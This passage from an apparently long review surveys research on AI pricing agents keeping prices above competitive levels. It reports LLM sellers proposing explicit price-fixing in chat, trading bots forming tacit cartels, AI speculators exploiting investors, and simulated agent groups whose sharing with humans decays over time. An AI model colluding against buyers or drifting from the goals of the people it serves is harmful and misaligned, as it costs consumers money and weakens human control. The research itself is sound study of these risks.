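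Cao and Hu argue that real models probably start above the dividing line, because business texts praise coordinated pricing, and that firms raise fidelity by setting models to give consistent answers. The first point is plausible, but nobody has measured the propensity of a model in use. The second assumes that both sellers' advice comes from one shared mode. Two separate queries to the same model share its general tendencies, but the randomness in each round's answers is independent. Something else, such as a news item or a demand forecast that both sellers feed in, would have to move the advice up and down together. The paper's formal model also has only two sellers and assumes that the provider learns, directly or indirectly, how profitable its advice was.

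*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* reaches a related conclusion with a model that doesn't include that retraining loop. It examines firms whose predictions about individual customers are correlated because they use similar data or the same pre-trained model. Stronger correlation leaves consumers worse off, and as customers become more sensitive to price, firms have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. In Cao and Hu's model, anything that weakens the link between the shared tendency and actual prices favours competition, for example when sellers use different AI providers or sometimes overrule the advice.

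### Patience and the threat of a price war

The older explanation of high prices relies on punishment. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, a seller charges an agreed or implied high price until its rival undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a seller cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it puts on next round's profit compared with this round's, between 0 and 1. Suppose each seller earns *C* per round while both keep the price high, *D* in the round when it undercuts the other, and *N* per round once both have returned to the competitive price. Keeping the price high for ever is worth *C*/(1 − δ). Undercutting now is worth *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

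δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

Suppose a seller earns 16 in the period when it undercuts, 10 in each period of collusion and 6 in each period of competition. The threshold for the discount factor δ is then (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6, where colluding and undercutting are both worth 25. At δ = 0.5, undercutting is worth 22 and colluding 20, so the high price does not last. At δ = 0.8, colluding is worth 50 and undercutting 40.

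Ordinary impatience does little to prevent collusion when programs reprice often. A firm that values next year's profit at 95% of this year's has a δ of 0.95 if prices change once a year, but about 0.9999 if they change daily. With frequent repricing, a low δ is more likely to come from the agent's instructions, such as to maximise today's revenue, or from a real chance that the rival will leave the market.

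Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this framework to study collusion between sellers who differ. Both sellers must meet the threshold, so one impatient seller can prevent collusion at a given price however patient the other is. But the threshold is lower for lower target prices. If demand is linear, as Keppo and colleagues assume, and a cheating seller drops straight to the competitive price, the threshold is half the target price's position on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). The monopoly price therefore needs a δ of 0.5, while a price 40% of the way there needs only 0.2. Two sellers with δs of 0.95 and 0.2 can't sustain the monopoly price but could sustain the lower one. In this model, unequal patience limits how much buyers overpay, but it ends the overcharge only if one seller ignores the future entirely.

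Hidden prices weaken the threat because a seller can't punish a cut it doesn't detect. If the rival detects a cut with probability *q*, the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *C* + *q*(*C* − *N*))

In the example with profits of 16, 10 and 6, the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion rises from 0.6 when the rival sees every price cut to 0.75 when it sees half of them, 0.86 for a quarter and 0.94 for a tenth. Each seller's temptation to cheat depends on what the other can see. If only one seller has good data on its rival's prices, that seller is more tempted to cheat, since its cuts are likely to go unpunished.

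These thresholds apply only when sellers punish a price cut for ever. Sellers could instead punish it for a few rounds, or respond to falling sales when they can't see prices. More importantly, the thresholds show when a high price can last, but don't explain how two programs that never communicate would come to adopt it.

### Two kinds of regret

Learning theory studies how programs adjust their prices and classifies the programs by their regret, which is how much more they could have earned, in hindsight, with a different choice. Two versions of regret lead to opposite conclusions about prices.

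External regret compares a seller's earnings with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Swap regret is a finer measure. For each price the seller used, it compares earnings in the rounds with that price to what the seller would have earned by charging some other price in all those rounds. A program has low regret of either kind if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does.

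A small market shows the difference. Two sellers with no costs compete for one sale per round, each setting a price in whole euros up to €10. The cheaper seller gets the sale, and if their prices are equal, they split it. Suppose both sellers charge €4, €4, €6, €8 and €10 over five rounds, then repeat the cycle.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
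| Price both sellers charge | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | |
| One seller's earnings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Its earnings if it always charged €4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Its earnings if it cut each price by €1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 27 |

Each seller earns 16, and no constant price would earn more, so neither has any external regret. Yet buyers pay €6.40 on average, when competition would bring the price down to €1 or €2. A seller that replaced every €10 with €9, every €8 with €7 and so on would earn 27, so its swap regret is 11. The pattern can last only if something coordinates the two sellers' prices, possibly advice from a shared model.

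Such patterns cannot arise if both sellers have low swap regret. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, cite proofs by Chassang and Ortner and by Hartline and co-workers that the average price between two such sellers converges to the competitive level. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that in a winner-takes-all market with fixed price steps, each seller's average profit then falls to at most the margin of a single step.

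Low external regret doesn't guarantee competitive prices in general, but many common learning programs still reach them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when two "mean-based" programs compete in the winner-takes-all market, their prices converge to the competitive level. Mean-based programs almost never choose a price that would have earned clearly less than another against the rival's past prices. The proof doesn't extend automatically to markets where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers.

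### High prices without threats

The guarantee for low swap regret fails if only one seller has low swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a seller, the learner, that deploys any program with low regret. A second seller then chooses a pricing policy to suit the market. This policy may ignore the learner altogether and draw each round's price at random from the same distribution. Such a policy can't punish the learner, yet both sellers earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would.

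For example, suppose the monopoly price is 1. The second seller charges exactly 1 with probability 0.37, and for any *x* from 0.37 up to 1, its price exceeds *x* with probability 0.37/*x*. If the learner charges 0.5, it wins 74% of the sales, and if it charges 0.9, it wins 41%. Either way it earns 0.37 per round. A slight shift in the second seller's distribution can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice, and a low-regret program will find it. The learner then makes the sale at nearly the full monopoly price about 37% of the time, and the second seller makes the rest at lower prices. Each earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

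This average matches the lower bound of 2/e, or about 0.74, that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically for what is achievable. The constants in their formal proofs are smaller. They also prove that if the learner has low swap regret, the second seller can use a fixed distribution such that neither side would gain much by changing its program. The high price therefore doesn't depend on either owner making a mistake.

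The result holds only if the learner commits to running its program while the second seller settles into a policy, and only if the second seller does not drift into a price war. It also assumes that buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to the maximum, which makes high prices unusually attractive to sellers. The main proofs cover a market in which the cheaper seller makes every sale, and an extension covers markets where most, but not all, customers choose the cheaper seller.

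### Whether to call it collusion

Many economists reserve "collusion" for prices kept high by rewards and punishments. On this view, high prices without such a scheme result from a failure to optimise, meaning that at least one seller could earn more by pricing differently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues quote this view from Calvano and colleagues, who draw on Harrington. Some of the models above fit this distinction better than others.

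| Source of high prices | Does a seller threaten to punish? | Could a seller gain by changing its own pricing? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared adviser that retrains on both sellers' results | No | Yes, by charging the low price |
| Grim trigger | Yes | No, if both are patient enough |
| Fixed random prices against a program with low swap regret | No | No, or hardly at all |

The shared adviser is an example of a failure to optimise, and the grim trigger is an example of collusion in the economists' sense. The fixed random prices are neither, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of collusion may need to expand. The legal test in the United States is different. They note that courts have read the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, as requiring an express agreement. Two programs that never exchange a message have not made one.

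Some researchers avoid the word "collusion". Bichler and colleagues do so because of its legal connotations, and Cao and Hu dropped it from their title when they revised their paper. "Supracompetitive pricing" is the safer term for the outcome because it describes the price without implying how it arose. "Collusion" fits the grim trigger easily, but it fits the other two cases only if it is used more broadly to mean any coordination at buyers' expense.

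A buyer loses the same amount of money in each case, but the remedies differ. Hiding rivals' prices weakens a grim trigger but would do little about fixed random prices, because the learner can find its best price from its own sales alone. Using different AI providers would help against a shared adviser, but it wouldn't prevent two unrelated programs from punishing each other's price cuts.

### Possible outcomes and actual ones

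Bichler and colleagues call repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory". In the example with profits of 16, 10 and 6, two sellers with a δ of 0.9 could keep the high price indefinitely. They could also charge the competitive price in every round, since neither would gain by raising its price alone. The theory allows both outcomes and many in between, but does not give their probabilities.

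Models of learning narrow the range of possible outcomes, but applying each one requires facts about the particular program. In Cao and Hu's simulations, identical models with the same starting point ended at different prices because of chance in the training data. Regret guarantees also apply only over the long run. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, markets of sellers that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price, or at least 270 years if sellers reprice daily.

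Formal models are harder to apply to LLM agents than to conventional learning programs. A conventional program has a written update rule, from which a mathematician can sometimes derive a bound on its regret. An LLM agent's pricing depends on its prompt, its memory and how the harness presents past prices, and none of these yields such a bound. An auditor could estimate the agent's regret from its record of prices, but the estimate would cover only the markets it has already faced. Experiments have found LLM pricing agents that quickly reach prices above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish 2024) reports that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt affected how high those prices went, and none of the formal models accounts for prompt wording.

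## Experiments with pricing and trading agents

In a laboratory market, researchers write the demand formula, so they can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices and see where the agents' prices settle between the two. They can also rerun the market with one thing changed.

Several experiments use the same market from Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which two sellers offer similar products that each cost $1 to supply. The cheaper product attracts more customers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing if both prices are too high. The competitive price is $1.47, and the sellers' joint profit peaks at $1.92, the monopoly price. If one seller charges $1.92, the other can raise its profit for that round by 22% by undercutting it at about $1.66.

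### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program. The program keeps a table, in which each entry estimates the future profit from charging a certain price after a certain pair of prices in the previous round. After every round it updates the entry it has just used. In the version that Keppo and colleagues use, the rule is:

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (this round's profit + 0.95 × best value available next round)

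If the old value is 5, the profit is 0.33 and the best value next round is 5.2, the new value is 5.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest value. It sometimes tries a random price instead, but does so less often as time passes.

The table has separate entries for rounds that follow a price cut by the rival, so a program can learn to charge less after a cut and raise its price again later. According to Fish and colleagues, the programs of Calvano and colleagues kept prices above the competitive level this way, with punishments that faded over several rounds, though nobody had programmed them to punish.

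It was less clear whether this could happen in real shops. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it. Other learning programs also behave differently. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other types in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller makes every sale. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended at or near the competitive price. One of the seven, PPO, maximises profit over many rounds, yet it usually ended there too, so a long-run goal is not enough to produce high prices.

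### Language models as sellers

An LLM can set prices without any extra training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two LLM agents into the market used by Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds at a time. Each round, an agent received its own cost, a price above which no customer would buy, notes it had written to itself, and up to 100 rounds of past results, including the rival's prices. The agents didn't know the demand formula, couldn't exchange messages, and had no indication that the rival was a program. The main runs used GPT-4, the only one of five models that found the best price when it was the only seller.

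Both prompts made long-run profit the agent's "top priority" and told it to explore pricing strategies. They differed in a few phrases:

- Prompt 1 repeated the goal of profit and warned against actions "which undermine profitability".
- Prompt 2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

Each prompt had 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with prompt 2 charged $1.69 on average and each earned about 28.6 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly pricing. Agents with prompt 1 charged substantially more, in some runs more than a monopolist would, and their profits came close to the monopoly level.

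GPT-4 already had the information in prompt 2's hint. When the experimenters asked agents with each prompt whether a lower price usually sells more, all 20 answers from each group were "yes". The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. A shop's owner would also find it hard to spot the problem by asking, since ChatGPT answered that it would not help a seller collude.

Prices stayed high when demand changed randomly, when products differed in quality, and when each seller had a different prompt. In those mixed pairs, the agent with prompt 2 charged less and earned more than the other. In another test, agents instructed to prefer early profits to late ones charged an average of $1.69.

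Fish and colleagues repeated the prompt 1 test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the median was $1.72. Average profit was 27.2, well below what GPT-4 had earned with the same prompt.

### Does worry about price wars raise prices?

The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war. An automated comparison classed 221 of these as closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and agents with prompt 1 wrote 60% of the 221. But the reasons an LLM writes down may not be the ones that drive its choices.

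Fish and colleagues tested whether a pricing agent's notes affect its prices by editing them, a method they call implantation. They returned to an early point in a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a warning about price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 3.9 cents higher on average than in the original run. Replacing the plans with sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 3.8 cents. Both tests erased the other notes, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

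The test shows that an agent's written warnings about price wars affect its price, but they don't explain most of the overcharge. The 3.9-cent increase is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the test measured only a single round's price in the first 13 rounds. The agents also rarely wrote such warnings. Implanted warnings raised prices by 5.8 cents under prompt 2 but only 2 cents under prompt 1. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with prompt 1 were already avoiding price wars without writing about them.

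After a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents with prompt 1 lowered their own price by about 1 cent in the next round, and agents with prompt 2 by about 0.2 cents. These responses are consistent with punishment but are only weak evidence for it, because a seller in this market that considered only the current round would respond to the same cut by lowering its price by roughly 4 cents.

### When the sellers differ

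Because real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents, Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers and their patience, data and model in the same market. Most of the agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a discount factor of 0. They ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, ending a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

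| Sellers | Average rounds until a run ended early | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | 159 | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 195 | $1.80 | 22% |
| Patient against myopic | 141 | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one doesn't | 151 | $1.58 | 7% |
| Large model against small (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 458 | $1.78 | 21% |
| LLM against a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | never | $1.51 | 2% |
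| LLM against a Q-learning program that is still learning | never | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 208 | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 542 | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | never | $1.51 | 3% |

For the runs that never ended early, the price is the lowest on offer in round 1,000.

Differences between agents in patience and data cut the overcharge by more than half. Without data on its rival, one agent held its price at $1.60 and missed the other's attempts to lead prices upwards, so the better-informed agent settled at $1.55 and took more customers. The Q-learning programs kept changing their prices, and the LLM agents eventually stopped trying to hold a steady high price against them. A difference in model size had little effect on the overcharge, because the larger model set a stable price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

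The myopic agent didn't behave quite as theory predicts. Under the grim trigger condition, a seller that ignores the future can't sustain any price above the competitive one. But in a typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the myopic one charged $1.60, although the myopic agent would have made the most immediate profit at about $1.55.

The figures for three or more sellers understate the overcharge. Keppo and colleagues measure every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but more sellers make the competitive price fall. Their demand formula gives these benchmarks:

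| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price the agents charged | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

Three agents therefore charged the full monopoly price. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller helped buyers, but with five, the lowest price was still about 15% above the competitive level. The five agents failed to settle on a common price, which is different from driving the price down by competing.

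A smaller test of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, gave more extreme results. Two patient agents charged $2.31, so far above the monopoly price that each would earn only about 7% more than under competition. Two myopic agents charged $1.05, barely more than their cost, although $1.47 would have earned them far more in every round. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the instruction about the future as a cue to be gentle or aggressive, without working out which price was most profitable. Differences between the sellers again lowered the price, but the patient and myopic pair still charged $2.00 and the pair with unequal data $2.09, both above the monopoly price.

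### One model at high and low prices

Bichler and colleagues kept the model the same and changed how it was connected to the market. Most of their agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In their main market, the cheaper seller makes every sale, each unit costs the seller 10 cents, and customers will pay up to 36 cents. With two sellers, competition would bring the price down to between 10 and 12.6 cents.

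They compared two main designs:

- A raw-data agent sets one price every round, after reading a list of up to 100 past rounds that includes the rival's prices.
- A summary agent decides only every 25 or 50 rounds. It reads a table of how much it has earned at each of 21 prices, without the rival's prices, and replies with a probability for each price. Software then draws its prices at random from these probabilities until the next decision.

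When each design played against a copy of itself, raw-data agents kept prices high and summary agents drove them down. Customers kept 15% of the available surplus (the gap between what they would pay and what the goods cost) when they faced raw-data agents, and 95% when they faced summary agents.

Bichler and colleagues returned to the market of Calvano and colleagues and altered the raw-data agent step by step to find out which feature mattered, running each version five times. Asking for probabilities left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the overcharge, as did replacing the raw list with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further. With the complete summary agent, which decided every 50 rounds, prices ended only 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. This last step introduced slower decisions and the probability format together,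 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting less often.

The agents' notes changed along with the prices. When agents saw raw histories that included the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival. When they saw summaries without those prices, only 3–6% did, and the rest were mostly about which of their own prices had been profitable. An agent that can watch its rival may hold back from a profitable price cut because it expects the rival to respond, while one that sees only its own earnings has less reason to hold back.

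Either design could attract a shop that now uses conventional pricing software. Over 2,000 rounds against four conventional learning programs, summary agents took 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by undercutting programs that were still experimenting. But one conventional program that made full use of the rival's visible prices took 71% of the profit against a raw-data LLM agent.

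A raw-data agent could also get a very simple program to raise its prices. In one run, the rival was a program that always raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. The LLM agent began to match the rival's price in round 3. A tie splits the sales, so the rival made a sale every round and kept raising its price. Both sellers reached the 36-cent ceiling in round 21 and stayed there.

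### Anchor and harvest

Prices behaved differently again when Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-data agent with a summary agent that decided every round. With the rival's price hidden from the summary agent, the two fell into a cycle that the researchers call "anchor-and-harvest":

1. The raw-data agent sets a price near the 36-cent ceiling. This is the anchor.
2. The summary agent finds that it still makes sales when it charges more, so it moves up to a price below the anchor and takes the whole market.
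3. The raw-data agent, which is now selling nothing, briefly cuts its price below the summary agent's and wins the customers back.
4. It then returns to the high price, the summary agent follows it up again, and the cycle repeats.

Over the last 100 rounds, customers paid about 26 cents, more than twice the competitive level. The summary agent earned 71% of the profit, even though its rival had better information.

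When the summary agent could see its rival's price, the cycle ended and prices settled into a stable pattern. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-data agent always charged 36 cents. The summary agent also charged 36 cents in two thirds of those rounds, and in the other third it charged one step less and took every sale. The summary agent earned 66% of the profit, and customers paid almost the full monopoly price.

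The raw-data agent might accept this because a price war would be less profitable. With 1,000 units sold per round, each seller earns $130 when both charge 36 cents. Losing a third of the rounds leaves the raw-data agent with about $87 per round on average, but a price war that ended at 12.6 cents would leave it with $13. It could perhaps earn more by undercutting occasionally, and Bichler and colleagues don't claim that either pattern is an equilibrium.

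Each of these mixed markets ran only once, for 300 rounds, so the prices are possible outcomes, but how often they would occur is unknown. The runs with more sellers are just as hard to generalise from. Three-seller markets that mixed the two designs ended at 11 to 12 cents. Three raw-data agents competing with each other kept raising and undercutting prices, which averaged about 26 cents by the end. With four raw-data agents, prices stayed at the 36-cent ceiling from round 74 onwards.

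### Do differences between sellers protect buyers?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that most differences between agents weaken collusion, but Bichler and colleagues find mixed pairs that keep prices far above the competitive level. The groups disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Keppo and colleagues compare mixed pairs with matched pairs, and prices are clearly lower in the mixed pairs, though still above the competitive level. With DeepSeek, prices were about a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price when the agents had unequal patience, and about a quarter of the way when they had unequal data.

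The experiments in which one seller couldn't see the other's price are the closest match, and their results do conflict, probably mainly because customers choose differently in the two markets. In the market of Bichler and colleagues, a seller that raises its price loses no customers until it passes its rival's price, and then it loses all of them, so it can roughly infer the rival's price from its own sales. In the market that Keppo and colleagues used, every increase loses a few customers, so a seller can infer much less about its rival from its sales. The agent without data therefore had little reason to move from $1.60.

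Other differences in design support the same conclusion. In the mixed markets of Bichler and colleagues, both agents aimed for long-run profit, whereas a myopic agent in the study by Keppo and colleagues had no reason to protect a high price. The agents in the Bichler study also knew the highest price that customers would pay, which gave them an obvious target. Keppo and colleagues don't list that price among the information their agents received.

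The choice of model may matter as much as the market. In the same market, the mixed pairs with GPT-5-mini charged more than the monopoly price, while those with DeepSeek set prices much closer to the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues have the stronger evidence that a difference between paired agents lowers prices, because they repeated each condition and found an effect in the same direction with two models. A field study they cite found that pricing software raised petrol stations' margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. But neither set of experiments supports relying on variety alone to bring prices to the competitive level. Running the same mixed pairs many times in both markets would help separate the effect of customers' behaviour from that of the model.

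### Agents that can send messages

Agents can also hold back from competing in auctions, even without exchanging messages. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. Competition should push the bids up to that value and leave no profit. Each agent kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt mentioned the benefit of low bids, and 0.6% when it mentioned the benefit of high bids.

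*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which agents in an auction could also chat. Each game had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. When a buyer's bid matched a seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint between the two. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its profit and explained how to send messages without stating their purpose. Agents could also stay silent.

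Many agents used the chat to fix prices. Sellers proposed minimum prices, urged one another not to undercut, and took turns winning the best trades. One Claude Opus 4 agent told the other sellers, "We need firmer commitment to 85+ asks." Another LLM, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. Across 13 models from 2025, the share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 26% for its V3 model.

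The messages leave little doubt that LLM agents will propose explicit price-fixing when they have a private channel and a profit goal. The percentages are much less reliable. They depend on the judgement of one model, which was also one of the models tested, and they measure what agents wrote more directly than what buyers paid. Some of the high-scoring games involved a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price with each other, which can shut out rivals but can also be ordinary bargaining. The prompt may also have encouraged misconduct, because it told the agents that another system handled risk checks and that these were outside their role.

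### Trading algorithms

Traders can collude by trading less. A speculator who knows that a share is underpriced can buy a lot of it at once, but this pushes up the price and soon uses up the profit. If several speculators have the same information, each is tempted to buy before the others do, even though they all earn more if they all hold back.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether trading programs would learn to collude. They placed programs that learn by trial and error, some based on Q-learning, in simulated markets with different amounts of random price movement. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they earned more than they would have under competition. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, describes two ways this happened.

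In the first case, the programs traded cautiously until a large price swing triggered aggressive trading by all of them. This works much like the threat of a price war, because a program that trades aggressively on its own risks provoking the others to do the same. In the second case, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", a program that lost money on an aggressive trade stopped making trades of that kind. The loss may have been due to chance, but the program didn't try such trades often enough to learn that they were more profitable on average. When every program made the same mistake, all of them profited.

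The two mechanisms probably differ in how well they would survive a new competitor. A trader that learned more thoroughly could exploit programs that had wrongly given up on aggressive trades, but would gain less against programs that respond to a price swing by trading aggressively themselves. In either case, a regulator searching for messages would find none. Goldstein told Rogelberg that the code contained nothing "talking explicitly about collusion".

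More recent work by Dou and Goldstein concerns programs that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A program that plans ahead can exploit this feedback loop. If each 1% rise draws in enough buying to raise the price by another 0.5%, an initial push of 1% eventually becomes a rise of 2%. Speculators who bought early could sell to these investors near the top, and the price could fall sharply once the buying stopped. The speculators would profit by making the market less stable, which is a more serious danger than overcharging.

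### What laboratory markets leave out

The pricing experiments represent buyers with a formula, so the buyers can't haggle, wait for a sale, remember which shop overcharged them, or send an agent to search for other sellers. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, 94% of potential customers buy something at the competitive price and 73% do at the monopoly price, but those who leave have no other shop to go to. Real customers may have more ways to avoid a high price. Their own agents could help them do so, or could make it easier for sellers to coordinate prices by reacting to price changes in predictable ways.

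The experiments also fix the sellers in advance. High profits would normally attract new shops, and a third seller would lower the competitive price from $1.47 to $1.37. Entry wouldn't guarantee lower prices, since three patient agents charged more than two in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. But a newcomer with low costs and few customers might have good reason to undercut everyone, and none of these experiments included such an agent.

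Bichler and colleagues note that real pricing also involves stock levels, many products at once, and sellers that change prices at different times. Costs change too. A shop that sees a rival cut a price may not know whether the rival is competing harder, clearing old stock or paying its supplier less, and a mistaken response could start or end a price war. Most of these experiments keep costs and demand constant, which makes it much easier for the agents to work out what their rivals are doing.

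In these experiments, no owner watches the agents, changes the prompt or replaces the software during a run. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, the agent with prompt 2 undercut its rival and earned more, so the rival's owner might well rewrite its prompt. An owner might also notice that prices had risen well above costs and be content to leave the agent alone.

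## Experiments on drift in groups of agents

The pricing agents in those laboratory markets kept the same model and the same instructions for a whole run. In experiments on drift, something about the agents changes as they deal with one another. There are three ways this can happen:

- **Changed weights.** Developers train the model further, which alters the numbers (weights) that determine its responses.
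- **Accumulated context.** The model stays the same, but the agent's memory, notes or written principles change, and its behaviour changes with them.
- **Selection.** Successful agents multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear, as in the formal models of competition.

An owner can clear an agent's memory in seconds but has to retrain or replace a model whose weights have changed. Selection is even harder for one owner to control because it depends on which agents everyone else copies.

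### A group bias that no single agent had

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one LLM play a naming game in which only the agents' context changed. At each step, software paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but the prompt didn't mention a wider group.

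With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents did not. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By their third game, they chose M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they responded to past failures. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q in only 45%. Once M had a small lead, agents saw it succeed more often, which increased the lead.

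A developer who tested one fresh agent would have found no bias. The group's bias is good evidence that interaction alone can produce behaviour that single-agent tests miss, since neither the agents' weights nor the group's membership changed. But because any letter would have worked equally well, the result provides no evidence that agents abandon their principals' goals.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents, which always played the other letter, it took to overturn a settled convention. The proportion ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter they tended to disfavour even without stubborn agents. An operator therefore can't assume that a convention will last just because most agents follow it.

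### The farming game with language models

In the simulation that accompanies the propositions on norm enforcement, Chassang let both context and selection act on a population of 100 farms. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision, and its weights never changed. Chassang ran ten simulations of 100 rounds each for each of four starting constitutions.

A constitution could hold up to ten principles of 50 words each, and it was the farm's only memory. After the farms had planted, traded and divided their beer, the round ended in three steps:

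1. Each farm had a 25% chance that the model would replace one of its principles with a new one, based only on what had just happened to that farm.
2. The model revised every farm's whole constitution, with instructions to preserve existing information and add useful observations, especially about which seeds grew best.
3. Forty farms died, and the others competed for the vacant places by the same rules as in the formal game.

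Three of the constitutions told farms to return at least 50% of their beer to humans but differed in their trading restrictions. Altruists had none. Altruistic enforcers refused to trade with partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refused partners who weren't selective about their own partners.

The fourth group, the pragmatic norm enforcers, adapted to the farms around them. They returned 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. They applied all their trading restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40% on average in the previous round.

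| Starting constitution | Alignment share (beer sent to humans) | Total beer sent to humans | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Stricter enforcement reduced output because a refused trade wasted both farms' crops. Harvests were almost identical under all four constitutions, but norm enforcers completed only about three quarters of their trades. They sent humans a larger share of a smaller total, so people received hardly more than from altruistic enforcers. That difference, 60 units, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86), and even the difference in alignment share is only borderline significant (p = 0.06).

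Pragmatic enforcers completed no more trades than norm enforcers, so the roughly 860 extra units that people received came from more generous sharing. In Chassang's formal model, pragmatic agents share nothing while they are a minority, but in the simulation their constitution required them to send humans 30% of their beer even when their trading partner had made no commitment to share. Chassang didn't test that fallback without the adaptive trading rules, so it may account for some of the improvement.

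Sharing declined under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three sent only about 6% of their beer to humans. The pragmatic farms sent a larger share throughout, but it kept falling too.

The farms' sharing principles weakened, gained conditions, merged with goals about growth, or were replaced by notes about seeds, which competed for the same ten places. Few farms became openly selfish. The refusals lasted longer than the sharing, and late in the simulations farms still rejected many trades, although this no longer secured much beer for people.

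### Rewriting or selection?

Chassang chose the high replacement and rewriting rates to speed up the simulation and reduce its cost. When 40% of farms die each round, the average farm lasts two and a half rounds, so 100 rounds cover about 40 lifetimes. The calendar time over which real agents might drift is therefore unknown.

Random rewriting could explain much of the decline without any selection. If each of the ten places is equally likely to be overwritten, a given principle has a 2.5% chance of being lost each round. After 100 rounds, only about 8% of lineages would still have the original sharing rule. If farms with the rule returned half their beer and farms without it returned none, the average return over the whole simulation would be about 18%, not far above the altruists' 13.9%. This estimate is rough because revisions can weaken or restore a rule and the model may share some beer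 without one.

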